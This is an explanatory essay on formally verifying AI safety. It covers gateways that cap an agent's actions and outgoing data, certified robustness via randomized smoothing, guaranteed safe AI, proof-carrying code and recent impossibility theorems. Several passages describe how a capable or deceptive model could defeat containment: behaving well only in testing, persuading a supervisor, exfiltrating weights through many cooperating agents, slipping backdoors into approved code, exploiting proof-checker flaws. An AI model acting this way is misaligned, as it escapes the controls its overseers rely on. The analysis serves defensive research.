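The best reason to build a verified barrier is that its guarantee is precise and doesn't depend on the model's goals. Training may fail to remove a harmful goal, and a model may behave well only during testing, but neither would let the refund agent refund more than £1,000 a day.

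Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem but misleading about the whole system, because a more capable model is more likely to find a mistake in the unproved code, exploit the hardware or persuade the supervisor. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a few weeks.

I think the barrier still helps with software flaws, because it confines them to a few known places where developers can concentrate their testing, and a repair to the gateway protects against the next model as well as the current one. But there is no comparable repair for a supervisor who can be persuaded.

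The main argument against relying on such barriers is that useful agents need a broad interface. People want agents to browse the web, write emails and install software, and limiting them to a list of three permitted requests would make most of them useless. Moon and Varshney accept that if the interface includes a general command to run programs, the guarantee is no stronger than the restrictions on that command.

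But a gateway can enforce some valuable limits, such as a daily cap on outgoing data, without a narrow list of actions or any understanding of what the agent sends. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and the gateway lets out at most 10 megabytes a day. Copying the weights through it would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years, however the agent disguised them. If 1,000 agents each had their own allowance and worked together, it would take only 100 days, so the limit has to apply to all of them combined.

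An agent can also have wide powers inside its compartment but only a restricted channel out of it, as the red team did in HACMS. A programming agent could run any command on its own copy of a project and send out only the finished changes. The gateway could check the size of the changes and which files they affect, but it couldn't generally detect a backdoor in them. If the company then runs the new code with access to its real systems, the agent may get past the barrier without attacking it. Someone therefore has to review the code first or run it behind a barrier too.

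## Proofs about what an AI model itself will do

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model working as a programming agent will never write a backdoor, though such a proof would be better than relying on someone to catch it. A proof connects a program to a specification, and with a language model both are a problem.

seL4's developers designed their kernel with the proof in mind. They kept it small, and they could redesign any part that made the proof too hard. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusts automatically. The code that runs the model is fairly short, and someone could prove that it does the arithmetic correctly. But that proof would hold for any weights, so it couldn't distinguish a helpful model from a dangerous one. A proof about behaviour would need facts about these particular weights, like the invariants in the seL4 proof, and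 nobody chose the weights to make such facts true.

Writing the specification is at least as difficult. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. The same advice about a medicine can help one person and endanger another, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed description of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A developer could choose an easier measure that usually correlates with harm, but the correlation may fail once a capable system optimises for that measure.

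### What can be proved about a network

Some properties of networks do have short definitions. A well-studied one is *local robustness*. An image classifier f is locally robust at an image x, with radius r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value. The property matters because attackers can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice.

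One way to prove local robustness is to follow ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is then between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each label's final score. If the lowest possible score for one label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label can't change. Like the argument about `clear`, this covers every input without trying any of them.

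But the ranges ignore connections between values. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6, this method calculates that a − a is between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always 0. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. An exact method can treat each unit's "zero" and "not zero" cases separately, but 300 such units have up to 2^300 combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these early, but large networks are still very hard to verify.

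*Randomized smoothing* avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns an existing classifier into a new one, which adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, A, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The new classifier's answer then can't change within the radius

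R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula works because moving an image a short distance r changes the distribution of its noisy copies only a little. In the worst case, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the probability of its closest rival rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Label A therefore stays ahead as long as

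Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ,

which rearranges to r < R. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

This is a small radius. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel. To stay within the radius, an attacker who changes every value equally can change each by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of √3 (about 1.73), so the guarantee doesn't cover that change. The guarantee also doesn't show that the original label was right.

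In practice the certificate is statistical, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. If 688 noisy copies in a row get label A, a tester can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.99. The reasoning is the same as for CompCert's clean tests, but this result is more useful against an attacker, because the defender generates the noise and the theorem converts the sample into a guarantee about every image within the radius. The radius grows slowly with more sampling, and would reach only about 1.9 if 100,000 copies all agreed.

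Because smoothing treats the network as a black box, it works on much larger networks than exact methods do. Cohen and his co-authors applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their classifier correctly labelled 49 per cent of the test images with a certified radius of 0.5.

A certificate of this kind would be much less useful for a language model, because no simple measure of distance between texts separates changes that should affect the answer from changes that shouldn't. Adding the word "not" to a request barely changes the text but should often change the answer. An attacker can also rephrase a forbidden request without reusing a single word, and the model should still refuse it.

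More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) concludes that quantitative and formal methods cannot yet provide strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. It is more optimistic about proofs for AI-written code, for the software around a model and for containment measures. The contributors included Dalrymple and Max Tegmark, two of the leading advocates of provably safe AI, so these conclusions don't come only from critics of the approach.

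### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his co-authors don't propose to prove a theorem about billions of weights. They define a family of approaches, *guaranteed safe AI*, in which the proof can be about what the model's outputs would do. Dalrymple was then at ARIA, a British government research agency, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the same idea. A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

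- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to manufacture. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the specification would set a maximum risk. The verifier would have to show that a proposed sequence's risk stays below that maximum before the laboratory made it. The network that designed the sequence could remain a black box, like the unproved code that chooses registers in CompCert.

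The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and fuzzing at levels 4 and 5. They want level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has covered after a finite time. At level 9, it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to check.

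They rank world models in a similar way. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. A single system can mix these, using a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

People are perhaps the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do, without estimating how likely each one is, and requiring the verifier to check them all. Moon and Varshney did much the same with PocketFlow by assuming that its AI might take any action. The method is sound if the set is large enough, but a large set can make the guarantee impossible to satisfy. For example, a verifier could not certify any chemistry lesson as safe if it had to allow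 for a user doing anything with it.

Doubts about the world model weaken the guarantee by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved relative to the model that the AI is safe for n steps. The probability that it is really safe for that long is then at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The probability that all 1,000 steps are safe is at least 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but this lower bound falls to 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from observation or expert judgment, not from the proof, so the final probability is only as reliable as that estimate.

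Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to monitor the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. If the world model was wrong, a trusted backup would take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe. They also suggest verifying an AI for a limited period at a time, since a shorter period is easier to reason about and makes n in the formula smaller.

### Replacing the network with code

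In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that the powerful AI systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy" to verify. Neural networks would still do the learning, but other AI tools would then convert what the networks had learned into ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof attached, known as *proof-carrying code*.

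Special hardware would check the proof before running the code. A graphics processor would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without one. The check is meant to stop misuse as well as accidents, because someone who downloaded a dangerous model would have no hardware to run it on. This would work only if all sufficiently powerful hardware included the check, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard.

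They argue that replacing a network with ordinary code needn't make a system slower or less capable. In their view, networks are powerful because they are easy to train. A small change in the weights has a small, measurable effect on the output, so training can improve a network step by step. There is no comparable way to search through possible programs. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

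Someone still has to extract the algorithm from the network. The network could write down what it has learned, as a scientist does, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI with human-level intelligence could do this completely, and by then it might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could analyze the first one's weights and translate them into code.

The Singapore document suggests how far this might get with the example of a physicist who could usually write a program for a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not for the way she recognises her mother. Song and colleagues use it to show that extraction would also limit what a system can do. Much of what makes language models useful may be more like recognising a face than steering a rocket. Extracted code as large and tangled as the network would be no easier to verify.

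Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about proofs has been more accurate. In 2023 they described seL4 as the product of "gargantuan effort" and hoped that AI would soon prove properties of programs much faster than people can. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries are a large step in that direction, although they cover ordinary software and mostly concern memory safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

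For a finite machine this is correct in principle, because checking every reachable state would count as a proof. But that proof could be far too long to write down, so a safe system may have no proof that people or computers could find. Failing to find one therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. Their stronger argument is the practical one that, without a proof, people have to judge safety from evidence that a hostile AI could manipulate.

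### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs don't provide strong guarantees about the physical world and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes earlier doubts from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, including his point that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

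Goertzel's point about physics is the easier one to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. But they acknowledge that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

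They have several replies to the broader objection that the world is too complex. One is that every argument for an AI's safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true and useful, because a regulator can challenge an assumption that is written down, but writing it down doesn't make it more accurate.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger to humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI with a harmful plan has to predict only the results of that plan, while a verifier has to allow for everything the AI might do. The AI's world model may also be hidden in its weights, in the same form that made verification difficult.

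Researchers are now trying to train world models instead of writing them by hand. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys this work and warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use, because mistakes in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analysed, and cites methods for measuring a learned model's error. Such measurements might eventually supply the ε in the formula above, but only for situations similar to those where the error was measured.

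The case for narrower guarantees is much stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that stops working outside a permitted area or after a set time. These rules are short, and most of what they depend on is inside the machine. The HACMS geofence was also a rule of this kind, but the red team still got an aircraft past it, so even a short specification needs testing.

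### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Three papers from 2026 prove limits on verifying AI systems. Someone who read only their titles and abstracts could easily conclude that proving an AI safe is hopeless.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, start from a difference between attack and defence. To show that a program is unsafe, it is enough to produce one input that makes it do something forbidden. Logicians call a claim of this kind, that an example exists, Σ₁. To show that program P is safe, someone has to establish that

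for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps causes no violation.

To call a program safe is to claim that it does nothing forbidden at any step of its run, which logicians call a Π₁ claim. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe. Take a program that first runs some harmless computation and then does something forbidden. The program is safe exactly when that computation never stops, so a procedure that could determine whether any given program is safe would also solve Turing's problem.

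In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. It passed every test he ran, up to a million steps.

Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer search doesn't remove the limit. Suppose an AI looks for ways to break a program and declares it safe after a certain number of failed attempts. Any computable rule for when to give up will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well the AI chooses its attempts. This is a good reason not to treat an AI's failed attack as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were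 unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one that he could identify. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker, and is rare in ordinary ones.

The theorems are about a procedure that must handle any program it receives, so they don't rule out a proof about one particular program. Kang and Kim make this point themselves and cite seL4 and CompCert. An invariant can cover every input and any number of steps, as it does for the refund gateway. A developer who can't prove a program safe can write a different one.

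Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable set of programs that includes every one it must accept and none it must refuse, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, works roughly like this. It accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

The theorems are also less relevant to a neural network than they may seem. A network with a maximum input and output length always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. There are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the obstacle is the size of the task, not Turing's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again when the model writes programs for other machines to run.

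The third paper makes a stronger claim that doesn't follow from its proof. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks at single interactions, each made up of an input, an output and a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an interaction x is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so random data is highly complex. His theorem shows that once n is large enough, a fixed formal system can't prove any statement of the form

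x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal system can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity, but a safety verifier doesn't need to prove that. If the policy is that the output must be shorter than 100 characters, for example, a verifier can count the characters and certify every compliant interaction, no matter how random the input is.

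Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of looking for one universal verifier. The suggestion is sensible, but his conclusion would undermine it if true, because the system would then have no proof to attach to a complex output.

### Four conditions for any proof of safety

Kang and Kim also ask what can still go wrong after someone has proved a system safe. They list four conditions that the proof relies on but can't establish:

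1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The logical theory behind the proofs is consistent, so it can't prove both a statement and its opposite.
3. The mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety.
4. The mathematical model matches the system that people deploy.

On the first condition, Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three flaws that AI systems had found by attacking it. An OpenAI agent had used one of the flaws to prove a contradiction in two different ways. Everyone who uses the same logic can share the work of building independent checkers.

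Consistency is probably the least worrying condition. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some doubt always remains. But every proof in a theory depends on that theory being consistent, and logicians have studied the standard theories for about a century. The doubt applies no more to a proof about an AI model than to the proof of seL4.

The definitions and the match with reality differ for each system, and an AI model is at the greatest disadvantage on both. seL4's main theorem is hard to read but precise, while "harmless" has no agreed definition.

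Kang and Kim illustrate the last condition with the package service in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's tests treated the service as a channel for fetching packages, and a proof based on that description would have been valid but would not have stopped the agents. An engineer could have found what the description left out by examining that one service. For a model that talks to millions of people, the description would have to include how those people respond to what the model tells them.
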